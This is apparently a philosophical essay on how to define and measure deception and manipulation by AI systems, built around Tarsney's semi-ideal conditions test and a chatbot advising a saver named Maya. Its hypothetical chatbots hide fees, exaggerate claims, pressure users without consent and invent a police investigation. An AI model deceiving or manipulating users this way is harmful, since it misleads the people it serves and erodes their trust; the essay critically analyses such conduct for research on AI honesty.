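A person can accept only the outcome, only the method, both, or neither. Maya moves to the managed fund in all four cases.

| | She would accept the method | She would not accept the method |
|---|---|---|
| She would endorse the outcome | The chatbot shows her both sets of fees and the twenty-year sums. She moves because she knows she panics, and would do the same after a weekend's thought. | The chatbot leaves out the fees. She would have moved even if she had seen them, but she would resent the omission. |
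| She would not endorse the outcome | She asks for only the case in favour of the managed fund, planning to look up the case against it herself. She never gets round to it. If she had, she would have stayed in the index fund. | The chatbot leaves out the fees. If she had seen them, she would have stayed in the index fund. |

Both replies in the bottom row fail an outcome test, and both in the right-hand column fail a method test based on Maya's acceptance. The tests disagree about the bottom-left and top-right replies, and in both cases the method test seems closer to what people mean by manipulation. When Maya asks for a one-sided case and gets one, she has made a mistake, but nobody has manipulated her. When the chatbot hides fees that would not have changed her mind, she is like the colleague in an example that Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil. The colleague would gladly lend you his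 book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking.

The outcome matters more to a regulator who wants to know how many savers end up in the wrong fund. Maya loses as much money in the bottom left corner as in the bottom right, and a regulator who looked only at methods would miss half of these losses.

### Asking in advance

Suppose a smoker asks an app to pressure her into quitting. She chooses daily messages about the money she has wasted and a photograph of her daughter whenever she walks into a tobacconist's. These tactics might well be manipulative if a stranger used them. But she knows how they work and has actually agreed to them, so the app respects her sovereignty in a way it couldn't by relying on hypothetical consent.

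Enoch discusses a similar case, a cafeteria that puts the salads at eye level, with a sign at the door saying so. A customer who ends up eating salad does so partly because she decided to go in. Enoch thinks she still loses a little autonomy, because she would have achieved more by choosing the salad without help, but he also thinks many nudges that people have openly consented to are not wrong at all.

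Advance consent covers only what the person agreed to. The smoker agreed to see photographs of her daughter, not a forged X-ray of her own lungs. She may also change her mind. Enoch describes a similar case, in which he insists on having a dessert he has sworn off and his son takes it away. He says the son offends against his sovereignty even while helping him keep to his diet. By the same reasoning, if the smoker tells the app to stop on the third evening, it should stop, even though her deepest commitments may still favour quitting and a calmer version of her might want the messages to continue.

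The case is harder if she told the app at the start to ignore any such request. Both instructions are then her actual decisions, so her right to the final say does not settle which should count. A one-day delay seems a fair compromise if she accepted it when she signed up, but an app she could never switch off would not be.

Maya could make a similar arrangement by asking the chatbot to talk her out of selling whenever markets fall. Another chatbot might infer from her past trades that she would welcome this pressure, and apply it without telling her. Even if the inference is correct, she had no chance to refuse, to rule out particular tactics or to say when it should stop. This chatbot could have asked her, whereas the doctor relies on hypothetical consent because his patient can't answer.

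## What does the semi-ideal test say, and how is it scored?

The smoker could tell her app in advance how hard to push. Most people who read an advertisement or a chatbot's answer have made no such arrangement, and Tarsney wants a standard that would protect them too. He thinks it should be stricter than the one people apply to each other. A lawyer may tell the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whatever she really expects, and nobody minds much. This does limited harm among people because listeners have learned to allow for it, and because nobody can outwit everyone else by enough to get far with it. An AI system can write to millions of people individually, and might mislead them effectively without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also trust it too much. Tarsney admits that he follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily take him past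 particular billboards or restaurants.

He sets three requirements for a definition that could support such a standard. It has to cover more than false statements, since a news channel can suggest that a group is unusually criminal just by reporting its members' crimes one after another. It can't depend on what an AI system believes or intends, because philosophers disagree about whether such systems believe or intend anything. And it has to be subjective, meaning that it should compare a person's beliefs and choices with those she would endorse in favourable circumstances, not with those that are true, rational or good for her.

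The subjective standard is meant to stop AI systems from misleading people for their own good, whether by hiding vaccine side effects, as in the earlier example, or by exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise. Tarsney takes no position on paternalism in general, but he says it is generally unnecessary where nobody disputes what is good. That seems too hasty, because almost everyone agrees that exercise is good and many people still don't exercise. But a subjective standard handles this case reasonably well. If a man would endorse taking up running, a reply that gets him to run is not manipulative, but it is still deceptive about the benefits if it exaggerates them.

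### Two definitions and a benchmark

Under Tarsney's definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to leave the addressee's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to leave her behaviour further from what she would endorse in those conditions. A statement can be any stretch of text, from a phrase to a long answer. Thormann quotes the definition of deception from the version *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025, which is essentially the same as in the 2024 preprint. The published abstract omits the preprint's claim that defensive systems without goals of their own could provide an important layer of protection even against more powerful AI agents.

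A person is in semi-ideal conditions if someone has shown her all the available information relevant to a question or choice, and she has had enough time to think about it, given its difficulty. Information is available if humanity as a whole can access it, for instance on the public internet, whether or not she had already come across it.

These conditions fall short of ideal ones in four ways. Maya would see only public information, so she would not learn about a manager's undiscovered embezzlement. She might not understand or believe what she saw. She might reason badly about it. She would also have limited time and help, so she could not, for example, debate copies of herself for a thousand years.

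Tarsney keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could put real people in them, or in close approximations, and find out what they believe and do. Researchers can't do that with a perfectly rational Maya, so they would have to decide for themselves what she would think, and might well give her their own opinions. The drawback of modest conditions is that the benchmark keeps some of Maya's mistakes. If she would misread the fee table even with a weekend to study it, her misreading becomes part of the standard for judging the chatbot.

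Tarsney uses "endorse" as shorthand for "endorse as rational or otherwise appropriate in her actual circumstances", as the person would judge from the semi-ideal position. In an earlier draft, he asked what she would do herself in that position. He changed this because, as Smith argued, an informed self is more useful as an adviser than as an example.

The change works well for choices, but the phrase "actual circumstances" is awkward for beliefs. Suppose Maya knows nothing about the two funds except what the chatbot told her about the award and the experienced team. Her informed self might say that, on that evidence, it was rational to expect the managed fund to do better. The misleading reply would then have justified the belief it produced. Tarsney can't mean this, since he says that the endorsed belief is usually the one she would form in semi-ideal conditions. So it is simpler to use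 that belief as the benchmark.

### Scoring what Maya believes

Suppose the question is whether the index fund will leave Maya with more money in twenty years. Before she asks the chatbot, her credence (how probable she thinks this is, from 0 to 1) is 0.30, because she assumes that professionals are worth their fees. If she spent a weekend studying both fee schedules, it would be 0.70. She would still have some doubt, because this manager might beat the market by more than he charges.

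The reply about the award and the experienced team lowers her credence to 0.15. That is further from 0.70 on any sensible measure, so the reply is deceptive. Suppose the chatbot instead tells her that hardly any manager beats the index for long, and puts it so forcefully that her credence jumps to 0.97. This moves her in the right direction but too far. Under Tarsney's rule, a statement can also mislead by raising a credence so much that it ends up further from the benchmark than it started.

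By subtraction, the forceful reply passes. Maya started 0.40 away from the benchmark and ended 0.27 away. But Tarsney suggests that we might more generally use a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a claim that is either true or false, the divergence between credences *a* and *b* is

D(*a*, *b*) = *a* × ln(*a* / *b*) + (1 − *a*) × ln((1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*))

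where ln is the natural logarithm. For each of the two possible answers, the formula compares the credences by taking the logarithm of their ratio, and then weights the result by how probable the answer is according to *a*. The total is zero if the credences are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping *a* and *b* usually changes the total, because it changes the weights, and Tarsney doesn't specify which of the two should be the benchmark.

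| Maya's credence | Difference from 0.70 | Divergence with her credence as *a* | Divergence with the benchmark as *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before the reply) | 0.40 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.654 | 0.766 |
| 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.247 | 0.462 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.357 | infinite |

The measures disagree on whether a credence of 0.97 passes because Maya has nearly ruled out that the managed fund will win. She gives it a probability of 0.03, a tenth of what she would give it after the weekend. This mistake has a weight of only 0.03 if her own credence supplies the weights, so it hardly counts, but the benchmark gives it a weight of 0.30, which is enough to decide the result. With these numbers, subtraction would let any increase pass, even to certainty. The divergence allows increases up to about 0.997 with her credence as *a*, and up to about 0.95 with the benchmark as *a*.

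With the benchmark first, the measure can be read as the extra penalty a person's informed self would expect from holding a different credence. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Maya's informed self, who gives the index fund a 70% chance, would expect a penalty of 1.07 for a credence of 0.97 and 0.95 for a credence of 0.30. The lowest penalty she could expect is 0.61, for a credence of 0.70. Subtracting 0.61 from the other two gives the figures in the table's last column. So if this is the right penalty, an informed Maya would rather have kept her original doubts about the index fund than become almost certain of it.

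But it may not be the right penalty. The rival Brier rule squares the difference between a credence and the truth, which is scored 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The informed Maya would expect 0.97 to do better than 0.30 under that rule, because 0.97 adds 0.07 to the expected penalty and 0.30 adds 0.16. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, reports that formal epistemologists have not settled which measure of inaccuracy is correct, or whether only one is. Fallis and Lewis can leave the matter open because they compare credences with the truth, and a higher credence in a true claim is more accurate on every measure. Maya's benchmark is 0.70, which a credence can miss from above or below, so the choice of measure can change which credence does better.

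This makes a limited difference in practice, because the measures disagree only about replies that push someone past her benchmark, and a developer could report those replies separately. It would be unwise to average the divergence that takes the benchmark as its first argument, since a single customer who said she was 100% sure could make the average for a thousand customers infinite. Subtraction avoids that, but it treats the step from 0.94 to 0.99 like the step from 0.50 to 0.55, although the first makes the index fund seem six times less likely to lose. That drop could matter a great deal if it leads Maya to stop keeping money aside in case she is wrong.

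When a question has more than two possible answers, learning something true can make a false answer seem more likely. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true answer or raises the probability of a false one. Fallis and Lewis object with the example of a street performer who has hidden a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the chance that the ball is under each of the others rises from a third to a half. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition your true discovery was misleading.

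Their other example has two signals in a row. Suppose the ball is under the first of three cups. The first signal changes your credences from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and the second then changes them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Skyrms's rule counts both signals as misleading, because each raises the probability of an empty cup. But together they raise only the probability of the right cup. So a scorer should measure all the answers at once. A scorer should also judge a chatbot's whole reply before condemning one of its sentences, because a sentence that makes Maya too confident does little harm if the next one corrects it.

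### Scoring what Maya chooses

Choices have no obvious scale, so Tarsney offers a rule that only requires a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the addressee choose a different option from the one she would have chosen without the speaker's intervention, and if, from the semi-ideal position, she would consider the new option worse in her actual circumstances. Without the chatbot, Maya would have left her money in the index fund out of inertia, even though she suspected that the managed fund would do better. The chatbot's reply gets her to move it to the managed fund. If her informed self would rank the managed fund below the index fund, the reply is manipulative.

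The scores for belief and choice can differ. If Maya knows she panics and would endorse paying a manager to stop her, the reply about the award is deceptive about returns but not manipulative. The forceful reply in favour of the index fund leaves her money where it was, so it can't be manipulative for this choice, even on the measure by which it is deceptive.

A ranking can't distinguish a reply that costs Maya $22,000 over twenty years from one that costs her $20. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory based on regret, in which the degree of deception depends on an actor's beliefs, actions and utility, meaning how much the actor values the possible results. A similar measure of manipulation would let a regulator distinguish serious cases from trivial ones, but the regulator would have to know how much better Maya thinks one fund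 is than the other, not only which she prefers. The money lost may be a good enough guide for savings, but it would not help much with a choice between two careers.

The rule also ignores options better than the two it compares. Suppose Maya was about to buy a fund that charges 2% a year, and a chatbot that earns commission steered her to the one that charges 1.1% without mentioning the index fund, which she would have liked best. Her informed self would prefer the 1.1% fund to the 2% fund, so the rule doesn't count the reply as manipulative. That is defensible if the aim is to find out whether the chatbot made her worse off, but not if the aim is to find out whether it took advantage of her.

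### What does "tends to" mean?

Tarsney's definitions concern what a statement tends to do, since a clear comparison of fees shouldn't count as deceptive just because one tired reader mixed up the columns. But a tendency is relative to a group of people and situations, called a reference class, and Tarsney doesn't specify one.

Suppose a company sends 100 savers the same message, which raises each saver's credence in the index fund by 5 percentage points. Sixty of them started at least 5 points below their benchmarks, so they end up 5 points closer. The other 40 started at or above their benchmarks, so they end up 5 points further away. The average distance falls by (60 × 5 − 40 × 5) / 100, or 1 point. If "tends to" refers to the average effect, or to what happens to most people, the message is not deceptive, even though it misled 40 people.

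The average distance can also grow even when most people move closer. If a message moved 60 people 1 point closer and 40 people 20 points further away, the average distance would grow by 7.4 points.

The result also depends on which group is scored. Suppose that 30 of the company's 100 savers are first-time investors, and that the 5-point message moved 25 of them away from their benchmarks and 5 towards. The first-time investors' average distance from their benchmarks grows by 3.3 points, while that of the other 70 savers falls by 2.9. The message is deceptive for first-time investors but not for savers in general, even though every first-time investor in the example is also a saver.

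It makes sense to evaluate a company's messages on the people who actually receive them. Otherwise the company could find out which customers a message misleads, send it only to them, and point to its good average among savers in general. It would also help to publish the share of people misled, because an average of 1 point could come from 100 people who each learned a little, or from 60 who learned something and 40 who were misled.

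When a chatbot writes a reply only for Maya, the reply's tendency could mean its effect on people similar to her, or its effect on her across the different ways her evening might have gone, including some in which she was less tired and read more carefully. A narrower class of cases makes the verdict fit Maya better but leaves less evidence for it. If the class contains only Maya on that evening, "tends to" adds nothing, and the question is whether the reply moved her away from her benchmark.

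### Compared with what?

So far Maya's baseline has been her credence before she asked. Tarsney uses that baseline in his example about beliefs, but for choices he uses what the person would have done if the speaker hadn't intervened. The two baselines can differ, because a person who gets no answer may look for one.

Suppose that if the chatbot had been down that evening, Maya would have found a newspaper's comparison of fees and raised her credence from 0.30 to 0.60. Instead, the chatbot's vague reply raises it to 0.45, and she stops looking. She is now 0.25 from her benchmark, closer than when she started, but without the chatbot she would have been only 0.10 away. If we care about how the chatbot affected her, it seems right to compare her credence with the one she would have reached by reading the newspaper.

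But the same comparison can excuse a deceptive chatbot. Suppose that without the chatbot, Maya would have called a fund salesman, who would have lowered her credence from 0.30 to 0.10. The chatbot's reply about the award lowers her credence only to 0.15, which leaves her closer to 0.70 than she would otherwise have been, but hardly anyone would say that this makes the reply honest.

Another possible baseline is a neutral answer. If a plain list of both fees would have raised Maya's credence to 0.65, a reply that leaves it at 0.30 has kept her further from her benchmark than the list would have. Under this baseline, withholding information counts as deception, which is controversial. Fallis and Lewis note that some researchers count preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception, but that most philosophers call this keeping someone in the dark and distinguish it from misleading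 them.

Fallis and Lewis side with the majority and accept an odd consequence. Female fireflies of one species imitate the mating signal of another and eat the males that come. At first the imitation misleads the males, because they think a mate is much more likely than a predator. Once they have adjusted, they infer from the signal only that either a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the signal is then sneaky but not deceptive.

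Maya's case is easier because she asked a direct question. If she takes the chatbot's silence about fees as a sign that they don't matter, her credence in the index fund falls, and the reply fails even when measured against her starting credence. A neutral baseline matters only if the omission leaves her credence unchanged. It also requires someone to decide which answer is neutral. A very full neutral answer would come close to the benchmark, so almost any shorter reply would count as deceptive.

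Theories that define deception by the speaker's benefit have a similar problem. In a game that Fallis and Lewis describe, a partly misleading strategy earns the sender 8.3 points on average. She would earn 6 by always revealing the truth and 12 by revealing nothing. Whether she benefits from misleading the other player therefore depends on which of these alternatives we compare it with.

A company comparing how much two chatbots mislead customers can avoid the problem. If similar customers end up 0.10 from their benchmarks with one chatbot and 0.25 with the other, the first is better, whatever they would have believed without either. For judging a single reply, the best default baseline seems to be Maya's credence just before it, because nobody then has to guess what else she would have read. That default misses the harm a vague chatbot does by keeping her from a better source. We should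 probably count that harm separately, since a vague answer can cause it without deceiving anyone.

### One reply, several questions

A reply usually affects what someone believes about many things. Tarsney defines deception relative to a particular question, so the same reply can be deceptive about one question but not another. He gives no rule for combining the results across questions, and the obvious rules don't work.

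If the test added up the changes across questions, the chatbot's original reply would pass easily. Suppose Maya's credence that the managed fund had won an award was 0.10. The chatbot raises it to 0.99, and after checking she would be certain. She is now 0.89 closer to her benchmark on that question, but 0.15 further away on the question of which fund will leave her with more money. The total is an improvement of 0.74, although she cares about the award only because she thinks it predicts returns. A chatbot that makes dozens of claims could make up for any serious omission by including enough true but unimportant ones.

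Almost every useful explanation would count as deceptive if misleading Maya about anything were enough. If the chatbot tells her that an index fund buys a slice of every company, she will understand the fund much better than before but be slightly wrong about which companies it holds. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds a related fault in Skyrms's theory. He treats sender and receiver as jointly managing a channel, each trying to keep a different kind of distortion low, and shows that the theory classifies some perfectly cooperative ways of doing this as deceptive. Tarsney's definition does not depend on whether the sender benefits, but it also needs a way to excuse harmless simplifications.

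The best weights are probably the addressee's own. A mistake about fees matters to Maya because it could change which fund she picks, while a mistake about the list of companies probably couldn't. When she has a decision to make, an evaluator can check whether the reply as a whole led her to a worse choice, which accounts for each question's importance without assigning it a number. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration may have no decision to make. One person may care most about wages and another about refugees, so the same answer could mislead the first about what matters to her and serve the second well. An evaluator could therefore ask participants to rank the questions by importance before the conversation, so that the chatbot can't influence the ranking.

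## Can semi-ideal conditions be specified?

A benchmark such as Maya's 0.70 depends on what she reads during her weekend of study, in what order, and for how long. Tarsney's two conditions, on information and time, don't specify what a researcher should give her to read or when she should stop.

### What goes into the briefing?

Maya can't read everything people have published on whether fund managers earn their fees. In ten hours, at 250 words a minute, she would get through only 150,000 words, about the length of two novels. So someone has to choose what she reads, and that selection can mislead her even if every item in it is true. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to go through them all, so the valet can influence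 the will by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top.

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts, *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, describes a gambler who thinks one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so she is too optimistic about both but rightly prefers the second. Someone then shows her a long, accurate record of the second machine's payouts. She lowers her estimate for it to about 2/3, still expects 1 from the first, and so switches to the worse machine. A thorough file on the index fund's bad years could mislead Maya in the same way if she saw nothing similar about the managed fund. A briefing should therefore cover the same years and the same kinds of cost for both funds.

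Armstrong suggests that the valet could ask the billionaire which qualities he cares about and pick representative photos that bear on them. This suits a test meant to use the addressee's own standards, but Maya can't ask for the fee schedules if she doesn't know that fees matter. An evaluator could instead count a fact as relevant if people who see it choose differently from people who don't, but a photograph of a destitute pensioner might qualify as easily as the fees. It is probably best to start with Maya's own list and let a supporter of each fund add to it.

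Tarsney's limit to public information also seems to leave out Maya's own brokerage statements. A sensible briefing would include them, because they would show whether she really sells in a panic, which is her best reason for paying a manager.

The public record also contains falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people reported more trust in AI after a model argued for the theory than after one argued against it. Corrections afterwards reversed the increase in belief. This suggests showing Maya a disputed claim with its source and the best reply to it. If the evaluator removed every claim he thought false, his own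 opinions would become the standard, which Tarsney wants to avoid. He can still correct a misprinted fee that nobody defends. He also has to decide how much space a fringe view gets, because giving it half the pages would suggest that experts are evenly split.

The test should use the record as it stood in March, when Maya received the reply, because a cut in the managed fund's fee in June wouldn't make that reply any more honest. But a company can change the record beforehand. Tarsney warns that AI systems can write product reviews and news articles in huge quantities. A fund company that flooded the internet with favourable reviews in February would shift the standard for judging its own chatbot in March. The evaluator can label whatever the company paid for, but he can't discard everything it wrote, because that includes the fee schedule.

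### Volume and order

A full briefing might overwhelm Maya. The best-known evidence for this worry is an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a grocery store. When it held 24 jams, 3% of the shoppers who stopped bought a jar, compared with 30% when it held 6. But in 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. These experiments also varied the number of options, and Maya has only two.

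A more serious danger is that the volume of information persuades people. *Chatbots can influence political views*, from the London School of Economics, describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with chatbots. Arguments packed with facts and evidence changed the most minds, but they tended to get less accurate as they got denser. So if Maya's briefing had thirty points for one fund and six for the other, the difference in number might sway her regardless of how good the points were.

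Order can matter too. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races in Ohio's 1992 elections and reported in 1998 that the order of names on the ballot affected the result in 48% of them. It nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger when the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties and when a race had received little publicity, so order seems to matter most to people who have little other information. After a weekend's study, Maya would probably be less affected by order than these voters were. An evaluator can check by having half of a group of similar savers read the index fund's pages first and the other half read the managed fund's pages first.

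### How long is long enough?

One way to decide how much time people need is to find the point after which more time changes few answers. Suppose 100 savers get the same briefing and choose a fund after an hour, again after two days, and again after two weeks. If 30 switch between the first and second choices but only 4 switch between the second and third, two days is probably enough. The evaluator still has to decide how many switches to tolerate, because a few people who are nearly indifferent between funds will keep switching.

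Semi-ideal conditions are harder to specify for a vote. Dozens of issues can affect it, new facts come out until election day, and a voter who studied politics for six months might become a rather different voter. It is easier to ask what she would believe about one party's tax plan after studying the figures for an afternoon.

However long someone has thought about a question of faith, more time may still change their answer. A woman who is wondering whether to return to the church she grew up in could think about it for thirty years. Believers may also tell her that she can't understand the church through study alone and has to take part in its life. If we take her answer after a month spent mostly reading sceptics, it may differ from the one she would give a year later, and knowing that the question is difficult doesn't help us choose between them.

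### Does a fair briefing presuppose a definition of manipulation?

Showing someone information is itself a way of influencing her. If the briefing manipulates Maya, her benchmark will be wrong, and it seems we can't rule this out unless we already know what manipulation is.

In the post on value learning, Armstrong argues that even a well-meaning explainer has to simplify, leave things out and emphasise whatever helps the listener understand. A clever manipulator uses the same techniques, and could mislead someone with the whole truth just by choosing the order in which to present it. Armstrong concludes that the only difference seems to be whether the listener comes to understand the situation better. One commenter replies that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answers that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we use some of our own values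 when we distinguish education from indoctrination.

His earlier post, *The limits of corrigibility*, makes a similar argument about corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system helps its user and keeps the user in control. It argues that a list of forbidden techniques would be useless against a system that could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. We would instead have to compare where the user ends up with where an idealised version of the user should end up. The system would then have to do most of the work of finding out what the user truly values, even if it only needs a range of acceptable outcomes.

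Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Armstrong was considering only outcomes, and that the system's motives matter too. They discussed a version of the example in which the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. Shah would object if the AI got the billionaire to focus on administrative costs because that made charities easier for the AI to evaluate, but not if it did so because it had noticed that the billionaire was frugal. Ideally, he added, the AI would describe the different ways it could convince the billionaire and ask which he would endorse.

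Tarsney's definition ignores motives, so he can't use Shah's answer to judge the chatbot, but he can still use it to choose who writes the briefing. An evaluator can find out who pays the writers and avoid telling them which reply they are helping to judge. But good motives aren't enough. In the same discussion, Wei Dai imagines an honest AI that overrates certain kinds of argument and tries hard to make its case easy to follow. The user could question it at length, get honest answers and still be convinced of something wrong. A conscientious human writer could mislead Maya in the same way.

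We might therefore prefer a writer who doesn't care at all what Maya ends up believing. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, rejects a similar idea for AI systems because he doubts that they could explain anything new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understood. As a compromise, the writer could care whether Maya understands the facts but not which fund she picks. For example, the writer could check that she can work out the first year's fees on $40,000, which are $440 in the managed fund and $40 in the index fund. This compromise goes a little beyond Tarsney's conditions.

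These precautions describe an acceptable briefing without defining manipulation. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compares this approach to computer security, where it is usually safer to allow only approved items than to block banned ones. A fair objection is that we chose the precautions because we already had some idea of what manipulation looks like. So the test can't completely define manipulation, though it can still be useful to a regulator.

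The list should also cover who presents the material, particularly if an AI system might do it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. The difference in persuasion shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try, and it disappeared when participants received a one-way message they couldn't answer.

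If Maya doesn't argue with an AI that briefs her, her benchmark may move towards whatever the AI favours. This may matter less for questions of fact. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracies whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Questions about fees seem closer to that case than to questions about the best time to exercise. But it takes little effort to put the briefing in writing and encourage Maya to argue with any AI that answers her questions about it.

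### Choices that change the person

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and changes what she cares about most. One of her main examples is having a child. Suppose a chatbot talks a woman who never wanted children into having one. If she had first spent a month reading and thinking about it, she would have chosen not to. Five years later, she wouldn't give up her daughter for anything.

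On Tarsney's definition, the chatbot manipulated the woman if we go by her judgment after the month's reading, but not if we go by her later judgment as a mother. Her later approval can't settle whether she was manipulated, since a brainwashed person would approve too. But Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally by comparing what each life would be like for them, which is a reason to doubt her earlier judgment as well.

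Sometimes studying a question changes what a person values. Armstrong's billionaire has such vague ideas about charity that a teacher could lead him to care most about health, animals or people from his own community, and any of these would fit his original values. It would be misleading to say that he would endorse one of them after reflection, because which one he endorses depends on who teaches him.

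The test can still apply to narrower questions in such cases. If the chatbot told the woman that childcare would cost half what it really does, it deceived her about childcare, whatever she would have decided about having a child.

### Requiring several procedures to agree

Probably the best reply to these difficulties is to choose several reasonable procedures and give a verdict only if they agree. Carlsmith hopes that most idealisations agree, which can then be checked case by case. Eliezer Yudkowsky included a similar condition in his proposal that a powerful AI should follow what humanity would wish if we knew more and thought faster. He limited the proposal to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" (quoted in a comment on Armstrong's post).

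Suppose three procedures would leave Maya with credences of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 that the index fund will make her more money, and we treat each credence as a benchmark. If we measure distance by subtraction, a reply that moves her credence from *p* to *r* brings her closer to a benchmark only if the benchmark is on the same side of the midpoint, (*p* + *r*) / 2, as *r*.

| Reply | Maya's credence | Midpoint | Result |
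|---|---|---|---|
| The award and the experienced team | 0.30 to 0.15 | 0.225 | Further from all three benchmarks, so deceptive |
| A plain list of fees | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.475 | Closer to all three, so not deceptive |
| The forceful case for the index fund | 0.30 to 0.97 | 0.635 | Further from 0.62 but closer to the others, so no verdict |

Under this rule, adding a procedure can remove a verdict but can't reverse one. That makes it fairly safe to include a procedure of doubtful quality, but it also lets companies exploit the rule. A fund company would want to add a weekend with its own sales staff, because one dissenting procedure would prevent a verdict against its chatbot. So someone other than the company should set the list of procedures before anyone sees the replies. The rule also can't detect a fault that all the procedures share, such as an important cost that every briefing leaves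 out.

"No verdict" shouldn't mean that a reply is acceptable. Otherwise a chatbot could say almost anything about religion or having children, where reasonable procedures are likely to give different results. Those cases need some other standard.

### A specification for Maya's choice

The table gives one possible specification for Maya. The right-hand column marks the points on which a reasonable evaluator could have decided differently.

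| | Specification | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Keep the $40,000 in the index fund or move it to the managed fund | Ignoring other options, such as paying off a loan |
| Date | The public record on the evening Maya read the reply, with a label on anything either fund company paid for | Keeping paid reviews in the record at all |
| Private records | Her own brokerage statements, including any sales when markets fell | Going beyond public information |
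| Facts | Both fee schedules, both funds' returns over the same ten years, and research on managers' results and on panic selling, plus anything Maya asks for | What is relevant, and why ten years |
| Disputed claims | Each claim with its source and the best reply | Which claims are disputed and which are simply false |
| Format | Fees as a yearly percentage, as dollars in the first year and as a twenty-year sum | Which forms to use, given Velleman's objection, and the assumed 6% growth |
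| Length and order | Ten pages on each fund, with a coin toss to decide which comes first | The page limit, and equal space for each fund |
| Understanding | Maya works out the first year's fees for both funds | Requiring her to understand anything |
| Time | An answer after two days and another after two weeks | When to stop |
| Procedures | Maya studies alone, or with an adviser who earns the same whichever fund she picks, or after hearing an advocate for each fund | Which procedures are reasonable |
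| Final question | Which fund should she hold, given her actual habits? | Asking for advice rather than what her informed self would do |
| Verdict | The reply is manipulative if she ranks the managed fund lower under all three procedures, both times. It passes if she never does. Otherwise there is no verdict. | Requiring all three to agree, rather than two |

Maya could go through only one of the three procedures without being influenced by an earlier one, so an evaluator would have to estimate her answers under the other two. If she would prefer the index fund under all three, the chatbot's reply fails. If she would keep the index fund after studying alone but choose the managed fund after its advocate pointed out that she sold in the last crash, there is no verdict.

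The decision about her private records could easily matter most. An evaluator who left out her brokerage statements would have little to weigh against the fees and would probably judge against the chatbot, while one who put them on the first page might well judge in its favor.

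## Does the test condemn the right statements?

Even if an evaluator has agreed on a briefing for Maya and knows for certain which fund she would endorse, the test could still give the wrong verdict. In most of the hard cases it is too lenient, because it passes a statement that the addressee would have good reason to resent.

### Lies that lead to the right choice

Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* gives several examples of people who lie to someone for her own good. The police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know his death was painful. A teacher tells a student that she is good at philosophy, hoping to make her work harder.

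If the student would still endorse working harder when she knew how good she really was, the teacher's lie is not manipulative by Tarsney's definition. The test therefore seems to allow the kind of paternalism he designed it to exclude.

But the lie is still deceptive about her ability, just as the exaggerated claims about exercise were deceptive about its benefits. Almost any lie that people believe will fail the test in this way, but there are two loopholes. One arises if we ask which belief the widow would endorse for her actual self. If she knew everything, she might decide that her actual self was better off not knowing, and then the lie would pass the test as a belief too. This is another reason to use the belief she would form herself as the benchmark.

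The other loophole comes from checking only people's choices, which is tempting when a reply touches on dozens of questions. Suppose Maya is about to move her money to the managed fund, and would decide against it if she saw the fees. A chatbot stops her by inventing a police investigation into the fund's manager. She ends up with the fund she would endorse, so an evaluator who checked only her choice would pass the reply, even though a good choice shouldn't excuse a false statement.

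This paternalism is milder than the kind that worries Tarsney, in which developers impose their own values, because the chatbot is serving Maya's aims. But she may also care how it serves them, and a company that felt sure of what its customers would endorse could always find an excuse to lie to them.

### True evidence left out

Anna hid facts about fetal development from Bob but told no lies. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" because she gave Bob reasons she thought were sound but secretly chose which ones he saw.

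The outcome test's verdict depends on how Bob would judge the facts after careful thought. If he would still count them against Anna's view, her argument may have led him away from the belief he would endorse, in which case it counts as deceptive under the test. If the facts would have troubled him for a day before he decided they didn't matter, her argument passes.

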